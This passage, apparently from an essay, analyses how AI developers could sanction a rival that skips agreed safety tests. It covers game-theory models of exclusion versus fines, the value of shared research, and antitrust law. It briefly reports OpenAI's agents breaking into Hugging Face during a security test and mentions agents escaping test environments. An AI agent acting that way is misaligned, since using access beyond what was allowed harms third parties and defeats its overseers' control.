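The discussion so far has assumed that refusing a defector does not itself reduce the refuser's payoff. A real developer might have to revoke access to its systems, pay lawyers to end an agreement, or deal with an angry former partner. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, excluding someone always takes something from the excluder's payoff, but those who remain can gain immediately because they divide the benefits among fewer people.

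Their main example happens to use groups of five. Each member can contribute 1 to a pool, which triples in value before the members share it equally. An excluder contributes and also pays 0.03 for each defector it removes. If one of the five defects, the payoffs are:

| | Defector | Excluder | Each contributor that doesn't exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody excludes the defector | 2.4 | none | 1.4 |
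| One member excludes it | 0 | 1.97 | 2 |

Members that leave the exclusion to someone else still do slightly better, by 0.03, than the member that carries it out. But if nobody else will act, a contributor raises its own payoff from 1.4 to 1.97 by excluding the defector. If it had fined the defector instead, it would have lost what it spent to impose the fine and gained nothing in that round.

This changes which strategies spread. Among four defectors, a lone excluder removes them all and keeps the entire tripled contribution, so it earns 3 − 1 − 4 × 0.03 = 1.88 while the defectors get nothing. More generally, excluders can invade a population of defectors if removing one costs less than

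(*r* − 1)*c*/(*n* − 1)

where *r* is the number by which the pool multiplies, *c* is the contribution and *n* is the size of the group. With these numbers the limit is 0.5. A lone punisher in the same position would lose 0.4 on its contribution and another 0.12 on fining the four defectors.

Second-order free riders, the members that contribute without excluding defectors, don't ruin the arrangement either. According to Sasaki and Uchida's formulas, excluders need to make up only about 4.5% of the population to keep defectors from spreading. When defectors appear occasionally, the excluders' share rises if it is below about 63% and falls if it is above, so it settles near 63%, with second-order free riders making up the rest.

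Punishment that reduces the punisher's payoff by the same amount doesn't last. If each punisher gives up 0.03 to reduce a defector's payoff by 0.5, punishers can keep defectors out while they make up more than a fifth of the population. But each time defectors appear, second-order free riders replace some of the punishers, until too few remain to keep defectors out.

Exclusion can fail too, if it is expensive and unreliable. When each attempt to exclude a defector succeeds only half the time, the outcome depends on the price:

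| Price of excluding one defector | What happens to a population of excluders when defectors appear now and then |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | It remains almost entirely excluders |
| 0.13 or 0.18 | Some members stop excluding, but defectors stay out |
| 0.28 | Too many members stop excluding, and defectors take over |

Sasaki and Uchida also assume that spotting a defector costs little or nothing. If excluders have to pay for monitoring, they do worse than contributors who don't exclude, and full cooperation is no longer stable. Paying for monitoring is harder to sustain than paying for exclusion, because an excluder has to monitor even when there is nobody to exclude. Sasaki and Uchida compare the problem to potluck parties whose members take turns hosting so that nobody can avoid the work. Five developers could take turns paying for audits.

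The greater difficulty in applying this model to developers is that it assumes a pool that is divided up, so excluding one person leaves more for everyone else. A safety report doesn't become more useful to one developer because another can't read it. If the shared benefit is knowledge, an excluder loses 0.03 of its payoff and gets no larger share, which makes exclusion another form of costly punishment.

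Some joint research does divide a limited resource among the developers. They might share a team of evaluators with limited working hours, or a cluster of computers for safety experiments, and B would get more time with either if A were excluded. Withholding a safety method from A could also give B a market advantage, but B might then want to exclude A whether or not A had skipped its tests.

### Is a fine ever better than a refusal?

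Punishment looks hopeless in Sasaki and Uchida's model partly because the players have no reputations. If members lose their good standing by failing to punish defectors, punishing can be in their own interest. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) studied this possibility in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*. In their model, one player at a time can help another, refuse, or give up some of its own payoff to reduce the other's. Everyone has the same opinion of each player, but that opinion is sometimes wrong.

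"Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment" examines all 64 rules for judging a player by its action and the standing of the player it deals with, combined with nine ways of choosing an action. Players can sustain cooperation in two ways, by helping those in good standing and either refusing to help the rest or punishing them. Under the rules that support punishment, a player loses its good standing if it refuses to help a defector but doesn't punish it. This removes the usual advantage of leaving punishment to others.

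Punishment is still wasteful, because players mistakenly punish others who have done nothing wrong. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2, and that punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5 and the target's by 2. If 5% of judgements are wrong, the average payoff is 0.95 when players refuse to help those in bad standing and about 0.83 when they punish them.

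Ohtsuki and colleagues find that refusing is always more efficient than punishing when refusal can sustain cooperation. With the numbers above, refusal can do so if fewer than 25% of judgements are wrong. Punishment is the most efficient choice only when between 25% and about 29% are wrong. Beyond that, players would be better off never helping. If punishment is made harsher, so that the target loses 2.5 instead of 2, the range where punishment is most efficient disappears because mistaken punishment does too much damage.

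Developers may face a different kind of error. A company that skips a test will try to look as if it ran one, while a company that ran the test will want everyone to know, so observers are more likely to miss a defector than to accuse an honest developer. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, added this kind of error to the model and reached a much more favourable conclusion about punishment.

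With the same payoffs, the two kinds of error compare as follows, if only one occurs at a time:

| Type of error | Refusing defectors is best | Punishing defectors is best | Never helping is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers assign the wrong standing | Below 25% | 25% to 29% | Above 29% |
| Observers mistake defection for cooperation | Below 50% | 50% to 75% | Above 75% |

When observers often miss defection, a defector needs to lose more each time they catch it. A player in bad standing loses 2 if others refuse to help it, and 4 if they also punish it by taking away 2. The harsher penalty does little damage because observers who miss a defection don't harm an innocent player. Murase finds that punishment becomes as efficient as refusal when observers almost never make mistakes in assigning standing to the actions they think they saw.

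The case for fining developers therefore gets stronger as skipped tests become easier to hide. In the example, if evaluators caught only a third of skipped tests, exclusion alone would fail, but exclusion backed by fines could work. Better evaluators would be preferable to either, because fines would be unnecessary once evaluators caught more than half. Both models assume that everyone shares the same opinion of each player, so they don't show that fines would work when developers disagree about who defected.

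People seem to use punishment sparingly when they can also refuse to help. In an experiment published in 2006, Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski let groups play a public goods game, pay to punish each other, and then decide whether to help each other in an indirect reciprocity game. Other groups could only punish. Players could move between groups, and more of them chose groups with both punishment and reputation.

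When players could use both reputation and costly punishment, they used costly punishment about two-thirds less than groups that could only punish, according to the Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases*. The remaining punishment was harsher and fell mostly on free riders. Punishment didn't disappear, although *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* suggests one might expect it to when a cheaper alternative is available.

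Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that each punishment round led to only one round of helping, so the experiment doesn't match their model directly. They wanted a test in which players could help, refuse or punish in every round and build reputations over many rounds. Still, the results support using exclusion for most offences and keeping something harsher for the worst. They are less informative about who would pay for the harsher sanction, because people in experiments often punish at their own expense with no prospect of profit, and a company's directors may be less willing to do so.

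### When both sides gain from the research

Much joint research benefits both sides. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models did, and two developers that build a safety benchmark together both get to use it. A developer that refuses to work with a defector therefore loses its own share of the benefit too.

Suppose that A has skipped its tests and offers B a joint project that would bring B a total of 2. If the other developers find out that B is working with A, they withhold research from B, which costs it 1 a round for four rounds. These numbers are only an illustration. If *d* is the chance that the others find out, B does better by refusing when

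4*d* > 2

So B refuses only if the chance of detection is above 50%. With one-way help, B would save 1 by refusing A, so it would refuse even if nobody were watching.

This threat exists only if the other developers condemn those that work with a defector, as they would under stern judging. Under simple standing, B could work openly with A and keep its good reputation, so it would have no reason to refuse.

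The necessary chance of detection rises with A's value as a partner:

| What the project with A brings B | B refuses if detection is likelier than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 or more | Never |

Exclusion is therefore least reliable against the developers with the most to offer. A small company with little research to share would be easy to exclude, but a company with the most capable models could keep its partners by making its projects valuable enough. Skipping tests might also be most dangerous at that company.

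B's alternatives also matter. If B could do a similar project with C that was worth 1.5 to it, B would lose only 0.5 by refusing A, and a 12.5% chance of detection would be enough to deter it from working with A. Developers that want exclusion to work should avoid depending on any single developer for an important part of their safety research.

### Who excludes the developer that kept dealing?

The threat against B also depends on C, D and E, which would have to give up their own projects with B. Suppose that B's loss of 1 a round comes equally from the three, and that each of them also loses a third a round. C would then lose about 1.33 over four rounds by excluding B, so it might prefer to leave the exclusion to D and E.

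The group can apply the same rule again and exclude C if it keeps working with B. But each time, there are fewer developers left to do the excluding:

| Decision | Lost by refusing | Lost if the others find out it didn't refuse | Refuses if detection is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| B refuses A, which skipped its tests | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| C refuses B, which worked with A | 1.33 | 2.67 | 50% |
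| D refuses C, which worked with B | 1.33 | 1.33 | Never |

In the last row, only E is left to exclude D. Even if E were certain to find out, D would lose as much by refusing C as by working with it. If C realises that D and E have no reason to exclude it, C can work with B safely, and B then risks less by working with A. So Henrich and Boyd's problem of pushing punishment back to higher orders returns, even though nobody pays a fine.

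A group of five developers might still be able to exclude one member from mutual projects. The chain is weak in this example because the projects are equally valuable and the penalties last only four rounds. If D's work with E were worth much more than its work with C, D would refuse C to protect its work with E. Companies may also care about a promise for reasons that the example doesn't include. But the group can't assume that everyone will carry out the exclusion just because the rules permit it.

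One solution is for developers in a joint project, such as a consortium, to write exclusion into their contract, so that no developer has to decide alone. B would still lose the benefit of working with A, but it couldn't gain an advantage over C by continuing its project with A while C ended its own. The contract wouldn't prevent secret dealings outside the project, so evaluators would need to look for those too.

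### What developers should withhold

Developers can avoid much of the problem by choosing carefully what they make conditional on testing:

| What a developer withholds | Effect on the developer that refuses | Does the free-rider problem return? |
|---|---|---|
| One-way help, when everyone already knows who tested | Saves the cost of helping | No |
| One-way help, when someone must pay to find out who tested | Saves the cost of helping but has to pay for information | It moves to the payment, where the group can exclude non-payers |
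| A share of something limited, such as evaluators' time | Pays to exclude but gets a larger share | Partly, though cheap and reliable exclusion survives it |
| A project that benefits both sides | Loses its own benefit from the project | Yes, unless others detect and penalise those who continue |

Panchanathan and Boyd's claim is therefore most likely to hold when audits are published and help goes one way, such as advice after an incident. The group would have to fund the audits, but it is easy to see who hasn't paid. Developers would then have no reason to leave it to others to refuse help.

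Withdrawing from mutual model evaluations is a poor sanction by comparison. The developer that withdraws loses a lot itself, and the evaluations may also be how other developers learn whether the defector has become safer. They could keep evaluating the defector's models while withholding help that only the defector would miss.

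## Would exclusion from joint research hurt the excluded developer?

Excluding a defector from joint research works as a sanction only if the defector values that research. In the five-developer example, joint research over twenty rounds was worth about 14.5 to each developer, nearly three times the burden of a test. The research that real developers shared by late 2026 was probably worth much less, because there was so little of it.

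### What developers share

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the weaknesses they found. Early in 2026, the companies and their lawyers worked on a legally binding contract for more such tests. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks on 21 September 2026. According to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would have kept the other's data. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that the deal left out unreleased models, which most need testing.

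The deal has probably lapsed, but the evidence for this is second-hand. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a podcast saying that it "was abandoned for unknown reasons". Both companies declined to comment. Reports also disagree about when the talks took place. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes them as continuing in September. But SBS places them early in the year, and cites a source who didn't know whether the companies had finished before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code.

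OpenAI's work with Google DeepMind is newer. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Part of this work concerns an industry body that the three companies have been discussing, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight but then planned to launch SAFA themselves by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

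The journalist 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that SAFA would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should keep their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. In September the planners hadn't decided who could join or whether SAFA would run tests itself. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded the Frontier Model Forum, which has similar aims, but 李 describes SAFA as a version with more power to act.

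### What a developer would miss

The last column here is a judgement, since nobody has measured these losses:

| Joint work | What a member gets | Position in late 2026 | What an excluded developer would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual tests of 2025 | A rival's view of its public models | Finished | Little, because outside evaluators can do similar tests |
| Cross-testing contract | Similar tests under a binding contract | Probably lapsed | Little, for the same reason |
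| Frontier Model Forum | A place to discuss safety and standards | In existence | Perhaps early warnings from other members |
| SAFA | A say in the standards, and perhaps recognised test results | Planned | Possibly a lot, if customers or governments rely on it |

OpenAI has already found substitutes for a rival's tests. In November 2026 it announced agreements with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the evaluators can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Anthropic would have had far less access under the cross-testing contract.

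Substitutes don't have to be very good to weaken exclusion. Suppose that whenever a rival refused to help, the excluded developer could buy a substitute worth 0.6 to it after the fee, compared with 2 for the rival's help. Over twenty rounds, its loss from exclusion would fall from 14.5 to about 4.9, slightly less than the 5 it saves by skipping a test.

A developer might even be relieved to lose cross-testing. Ehsan points out that the tester learns where a rival's safeguards fail and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. If the tester warns the developer in writing and the developer releases the model anyway, the warning could become evidence in court. These risks may explain why the contract lapsed, and a defector excluded from cross-testing would no longer face them.

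Tests of unreleased models would probably be worth more. In September Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, proposed that rival developers review each other's models before release. Such reviews would give a developer more to lose from exclusion, but they would also expose more of its secrets. Sam Altman has preferred independent evaluators, according to SBS.

SAFA could matter more than any of these if banks, hospitals and governments began to ask for its approval. But a developer that skipped SAFA's tests would then be hurt by lacking approval, whether or not it lost any joint research. SAFA should also want to test such a developer, and expelling it would make that harder.

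Some developers don't seem to want membership. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. 李 writes that the planners didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. A developer that prefers to stay out is unlikely to worry about expulsion.

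### When losing cooperation outweighs the saving

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make a company more willing to cooperate:

- High trust: it is confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: it gains a lot when everyone cooperates.
- Low exposure: it loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- Low advantage: it gains little by defecting while the others cooperate.
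- Shared downside: it does badly when nobody cooperates.

They combine these in one condition. If *p* is the chance that the other party cooperates, a company should cooperate when

*p* × (payoff if both cooperate) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff from cooperating alone) > *p* × (payoff from defecting alone) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if both defect)

Their game has two players, so we can treat the other four developers as a bloc that either tests and shares research or does neither. With twenty expected rounds of joint research, the fifth developer's payoffs are:

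| Factor | Outcome | Defectors keep joint research | Defectors lose joint research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | All five test | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Low exposure | It tests alone | −5 | −5 |
| Low advantage | It skips while the others test | 24.5 | 10 |
| Shared downside | Nobody tests | 0 | 0 |

Skipping tests is better by 5 at any *p* if defectors keep their joint research, but if they lose it, testing is better once *p* is above about 35%. Exclusion changes only the advantage from defecting, so it gives no reason to test to a developer that expects everyone else to skip.

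Exclusion might also reduce trust. Askell and colleagues value joint research partly because it shows companies what the others are working on, and the group would know less about an excluded developer's work. They warn that distrust can spiral, since a company that sees another losing trust in it has reason to trust that company less in return. They think some forgiveness can break the spiral, which is another reason to readmit a defector as soon as it has run the missed test.

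### A leader has less to lose

In the mutual aid game, all developers value help equally. But a developer well ahead of its rivals may already know most of what they could tell it. Suppose one of the five developers is such a leader, and help that lowers the giver's payoff by 1 raises the leader's by only 1.2 instead of 2. Exclusion then lowers the leader's payoff by about 2.9 over twenty rounds. Skipping a test saves it 5, so it still gains about 2.1 overall.

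| Value to the leader of help that costs 1 | Loss from exclusion | Enough to cover a test that costs 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.9 | No |
| 1.3 | 4.3 | No |
| 1.4 | 5.8 | Yes |
| 2 (an ordinary developer) | 14.5 | Yes |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. The threat of exclusion is much weaker for the leader because it depends on the difference between what the leader receives and what it gives. At a value of 1.2, the leader would have to expect about 35 rounds of joint research for exclusion to deter it, compared with about seven for an ordinary developer.

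A leader may also need help less often. Exclusion would again be too weak if the leader valued help at the full 2 but needed it in fewer than about one round in seven, instead of one in five.

If the leader stopped sharing once the other four developers excluded it, they would lose about 3.6 each, or 14.5 in total, while the leader would lose 2.9. The four might reasonably decide that the sanction wasn't worth it.

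However, a large lead reduces the temptation to skip tests. Askell and colleagues cite work on research races in which a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. They expect close competition to make cooperation harder. The worst case may be a leader that has little to learn from its rivals but still worries that they will overtake it.

There are two ways to keep such a leader in the agreement without a stronger threat. One is to reduce the burden of testing. If shared tools cut it from 5 to 2.5, a loss of 2.9 would be enough to deter the leader from skipping tests. The other is to pay the leader. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation is more likely when the parties can redistribute its gains. Here the four others would each need to offer only a little over 0.5, and each gains 2.5 from the leader's testing alone. But paying one company to keep its promise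 may lead others to threaten to break theirs so that they are paid too.

### What race models find about well-connected developers

The leader's conduct could matter more than anyone else's if other developers copy it. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* by placing the race between SAFE and UNSAFE developers on a network. Each developer races only against its neighbours in the network, earns the sum of its payoffs from those races, and tends to copy neighbours that earn more.

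When every developer has the same number of links, the network makes almost no difference. The results change when a few developers, called hubs, have many links and most have few. In short races, where the prize for finishing first dominates, developers then play UNSAFE much less in the dilemma zone, and hubs lead the move to SAFE. In long races, where the market benefit in each round matters more, hubs tend to prefer UNSAFE, even at levels of risk where all the developers would do better by being SAFE.

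Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently SAFE, starting with those with the most links. In long races, fixing only the most connected developer in a population of a thousand was usually enough to make everyone SAFE. This happened even when the risk was so low that the developers would have earned more by being UNSAFE. Short races needed more permanently SAFE developers, and when there were too few, giving them extra money or speed didn't help.

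If real developers behaved like this, winning over the best-connected one would do more than threatening all of them equally. That would be a problem for exclusion, which has the least effect on a developer that needs little from the others.

The model has neither reputation nor exclusion, though, and its links are races rather than research partnerships. A hub is a developer that competes with many others, not necessarily one that is technically ahead. If five developers all compete with each other, they have equal numbers of links, so there are no hubs, and Cimpeanu and colleagues find no hub effect in that case. The effect also largely disappears when they divide each developer's payoff by its number of links. The result is probably more relevant to the wider industry, where a few large developers compete in many markets and hundreds of smaller companies watch them.

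### Does exclusion make an unsafe developer more dangerous?

A developer that skips its tests may need safety research the most. If other developers withhold a method for keeping agents inside a secure test environment, its agents are more likely to escape, and this may harm its rivals and the public.

This can reverse the calculation that made refusal attractive. Suppose B has a method that would cut the chance of a serious accident at A from 10% to 6%, and that such an accident would lower B's payoff by 30. Sharing the method would lower B's payoff by 1, but the reduced accident risk would raise it by 1.2 on average, so B would lose 0.2 by refusing. When the research prevents accidents, excluding another developer may therefore hurt the developer that does it, even without counting the harm to the public.

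One reply is that a small loss of safety now may be worthwhile if the threat of exclusion makes everyone test later. This is reasonable if the threat nearly always works and the exclusion is short. It is much less convincing when the defector is a leader that exclusion hardly hurts, because the others then bear the extra risk and get no extra testing in return.

A better response is to withhold something that makes the defector faster rather than safer. Askell and colleagues suggest early access to the newest computing hardware as an incentive for good behaviour. A developer that skipped its tests could be made to wait longer for new chips, which would slow it down, while still receiving every safety method and incident report. This might also work better against a leader, which may have little use for its rivals' advice but needs computing power as much as they do.

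But developers mostly don't have these things to withhold from each other. The reported terms of the cross-testing contract covered access to commercial models for testing, not research on making models more capable. Chip makers and cloud companies control much of the hardware, and they earn money by supplying it. Microsoft, for example, held roughly 27% of OpenAI and had also invested in Anthropic, according to Ehsan. A supplier in that position would hurt itself by slowing either company. Competition law may also limit such refusals.

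Withholding computing power could backfire too, because safety tests need computing time and a developer with less of it might cut testing before it cut training. To prevent this, the supplier would have to restore access as soon as the developer ran the missed tests, making testing the quickest way to get chips.

### How rivals treated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

No developer is publicly known to have refused joint work with another for skipping agreed safety tests. The closest thing to a trial came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, which gave OpenAI's rivals an obvious opportunity to exclude it over its safety record.

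They appear to have moved closer to OpenAI instead. Lehane's "several weeks" of work with Anthropic and Google must have begun after the incident or continued through it. By late September the three companies were planning SAFA together. In December OpenAI and the other signatories of the White House accord met officials to discuss how to carry it out, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

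The one possible exception is the cross-testing contract. If Anthropic had abandoned it because of the incident, that would be the first known case of exclusion among frontier developers, but nobody has reported that it did. The companies' fears about secrets and lawsuits would explain the outcome equally well, and Anthropic's other work with OpenAI makes a deliberate sanction less likely.

The incident is imperfect evidence for or against the theory, because it happened while OpenAI was running a test, not skipping one. Its rivals may have thought it had been careless but hadn't broken an agreement. They also had good reason to work with it, since the same thing could happen to them. If withholding safety research makes accidents more likely, closer cooperation was probably the right response.

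The pressure on OpenAI came largely from elsewhere. In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI linked its agreements with the four evaluators to its commitments under the White House accord, and ITPro says the company was acting under political pressure.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

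Anthropic also gave its rivals a possible reason to object. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

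This condition fits the collective action problem well. A developer with a large lead can pause and stay ahead, but one in a close race loses its position if it pauses. The change also shows how much a promise can depend on what rivals do.

No rival is known to have withheld joint research from Anthropic for dropping its pledge. Seven months later, OpenAI and Google were working with it on common standards. Anthropic had made the pledge on its own and changed it openly, which is different from skipping an agreed test. Its rivals may not have wanted to punish it for giving up a commitment that most of them had never made. Anthropic also delayed pretraining in November, which shows that it was still willing to slow down without the old pledge.

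The lack of exclusions so far is therefore weak evidence about what developers would do if one of them broke a shared promise. They have had few shared promises to break, and even the accord's minimum standards weren't due until 2027. There is stronger evidence that a defector would lose little. OpenAI could replace a rival's tests within months, and Meta saw little reason to join the others.

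## May competitors lawfully refuse to work with a defector?

Developers might also hesitate to exclude a defector because doing so together could break competition law. In the mutual aid game, four developers that refuse to help a fifth are only saving resources, but under US law, competitors that agree not to deal with another company may be forming a group boycott, which can be illegal even if their motives are good. A boycott may leave the excluded company unable to compete, and its customers then lose a choice.

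This legal risk could bring back the free-rider problem, because each developer would prefer to leave the refusing to others. Over twenty rounds, one defector among five developers would need help about four times, so each developer that refuses saves about 4. Suppose the defector could sue each of them for a loss of 10. Successful antitrust plaintiffs normally collect three times their loss, or 30 here. Even without legal fees, refusing would then leave a developer worse off if its chance of losing the case were above about 13%.

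### Refusing alone, in parallel or by agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements between two or more parties.

A developer that decides on its own not to work with a defector is usually acting lawfully. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised that a company may generally choose its trading partners and announce in advance when it will refuse to deal. So B could publish a policy of withholding help from any developer that skips its tests. A dominant company has less freedom under Section 2 of the Act, which covers monopolies. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and the Court upheld a verdict against the larger owner.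 Courts have since read that case narrowly, but a dominant developer that ended joint research without a good reason would still risk liability.

Several developers might also refuse to work with the same defector without having agreed to do so. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), parallel conduct alone isn't enough to prove a conspiracy. Judges look for further evidence, such as conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone.

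This test fits the theory of exclusion well, because the refusals that create no free-rider problem are also the easiest to explain without a conspiracy. A developer that refuses one-way help saves resources, so it has its own reason to refuse. But a developer that gives up a valuable joint project seems to be acting against its own interest, unless it expects the others to do the same.

The legal risk also depends on how developers learn of the offence. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared software. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the court thought an agreement was plausible because of the exchange of private data and each hotel's alleged knowledge that its rivals supplied data too. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas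 hotels in 2025. Four developers that read about a skipped test in a public report and then refuse to share are probably safer than four that first exchange private reports about it.

A pending lawsuit could make even public statements risky. On 18 September 2026, AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They rely heavily on Amodei's September essay and the other companies' public support for it on the same day. The subscribers do not object to each company deciding separately to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). If a court accepted that public endorsements amounted to an agreement, developers might also be wary of publicly endorsing B's refusal.

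### How courts judge an agreed refusal

When developers clearly have an agreement, such as a consortium's membership contract, courts ask whether it restrains trade unreasonably. Under the per se rule, they condemn some agreements without examining their effects, normally agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, such as by producing a better product. If they do, the challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

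Safety doesn't automatically count as a benefit to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. Developers would do better to argue that expelling a defector makes joint research possible, because members won't share incident reports with a company that breaks the group's rules.

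Group boycotts can fall under either rule. These Supreme Court cases are the most relevant to a consortium that sets safety tests:

| Case | What happened | What the Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) | Clothing and textile makers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs | The boycott was illegal, even if the copying was wrong |
| *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) | A trade association refused to approve a gas burner, and its members allegedly refused to supply gas for it | The burner's maker could sue |
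| *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) | The exchange made members cut their direct lines to a Texas broker without giving him a hearing | Its power to regulate members didn't excuse this |
| *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) | People connected to a competitor used the society's name to suggest that a rival's safety device was unsafe | The society was liable |
| *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) | A buying cooperative expelled a member without a hearing | The per se rule didn't apply unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed |
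| *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) | Steel companies packed a meeting to keep plastic pipes for wiring out of a safety code | The defendant couldn't claim the immunity that protects lobbying of governments |

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* is the closest case to a consortium expelling a defector, and it is fairly encouraging. The Court accepted that a cooperative needs rules to work well and that expelling a member who breaks them doesn't necessarily harm competition. *Radiant Burners* is more worrying for any plan to make chip or cloud companies refuse service to developers that fail an industry test.

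Courts treat groups most harshly when they punish outsiders for dealing with their target. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court noted that it had generally reserved the per se rule for boycotts in which powerful companies pressure suppliers or customers not to deal with a competitor. The dressmakers did this when they cut off shops that stocked copies.

Stern judging has a similar effect, because C loses its good standing by helping A. Simple standing lets C help A without a penalty, so a consortium that follows it would face much less legal risk. But when research benefits both sides, developers might refuse to work with a defector only if they expect a penalty for continuing, so the rule that best supports exclusion is also the riskiest to put in a contract.

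### What the research cooperation statute covers

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) gives joint research some protection. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts must judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, and that the act can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. With that limit, a developer that lost in court in the earlier example would pay 10 instead of 30, so refusing would be worthwhile unless the chance of losing was above 40%. Joint ventures have to notify the government to get the limit, and they can sometimes recover their legal fees if they win.

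Jointly testing models and exchanging technical findings would probably qualify. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* points out that the guarantee of the rule of reason applies to making or carrying out a contract. Developers that cooperate informally may therefore not get it.

The statute doesn't protect several kinds of agreement that a sanction might depend on. These include agreements to restrict what members sell, divide a market or exchange commercial information the research doesn't require. They also include restrictions on members' other research, and on sharing work developed outside the venture, unless the venture reasonably needs them to prevent misuse of confidential information or of its results.

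The statute would therefore probably cover a consortium contract that stops A from receiving the consortium's own findings after A skips a test, but probably not a clause that stops B from working with A on a separate project. So the earlier suggestion that developers write exclusion into a joint contract is safest when the contract applies only to the joint project.

The NCRPA also protects organisations that develop standards, but only if their procedures are open, balance different interests, and provide due process and appeals. This protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part, so it might cover the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning but not its members.

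### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition. It also covers "concerted practices", meaning coordination short of an agreement, so developers that informally coordinate their refusals could still break it. The treaty allows such an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions and doesn't eliminate competition.

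An EU regulation from 2023 automatically exempts many research agreements between competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25%. The largest developers might exceed that share. For industry standards, the European Commission favours open participation, transparent procedures, fair access and no obligation to comply. A consortium that expelled members for skipping its tests would have difficulty meeting the last condition and would need to explain why the tests had to be mandatory.

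### Promising to pause is riskier than promising to test

The legality of exclusion also depends on the promise it enforces. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more demanding promise than testing in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme:

1. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
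4. They investigate the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this, whose legal risks *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* compares:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with no commitment | Low, because there is no agreement |
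| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | High, because courts may see a per se illegal restriction on output |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | Considerable, though objective tests give developers a better defence |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None under antitrust law, because developers are obeying a legal duty |

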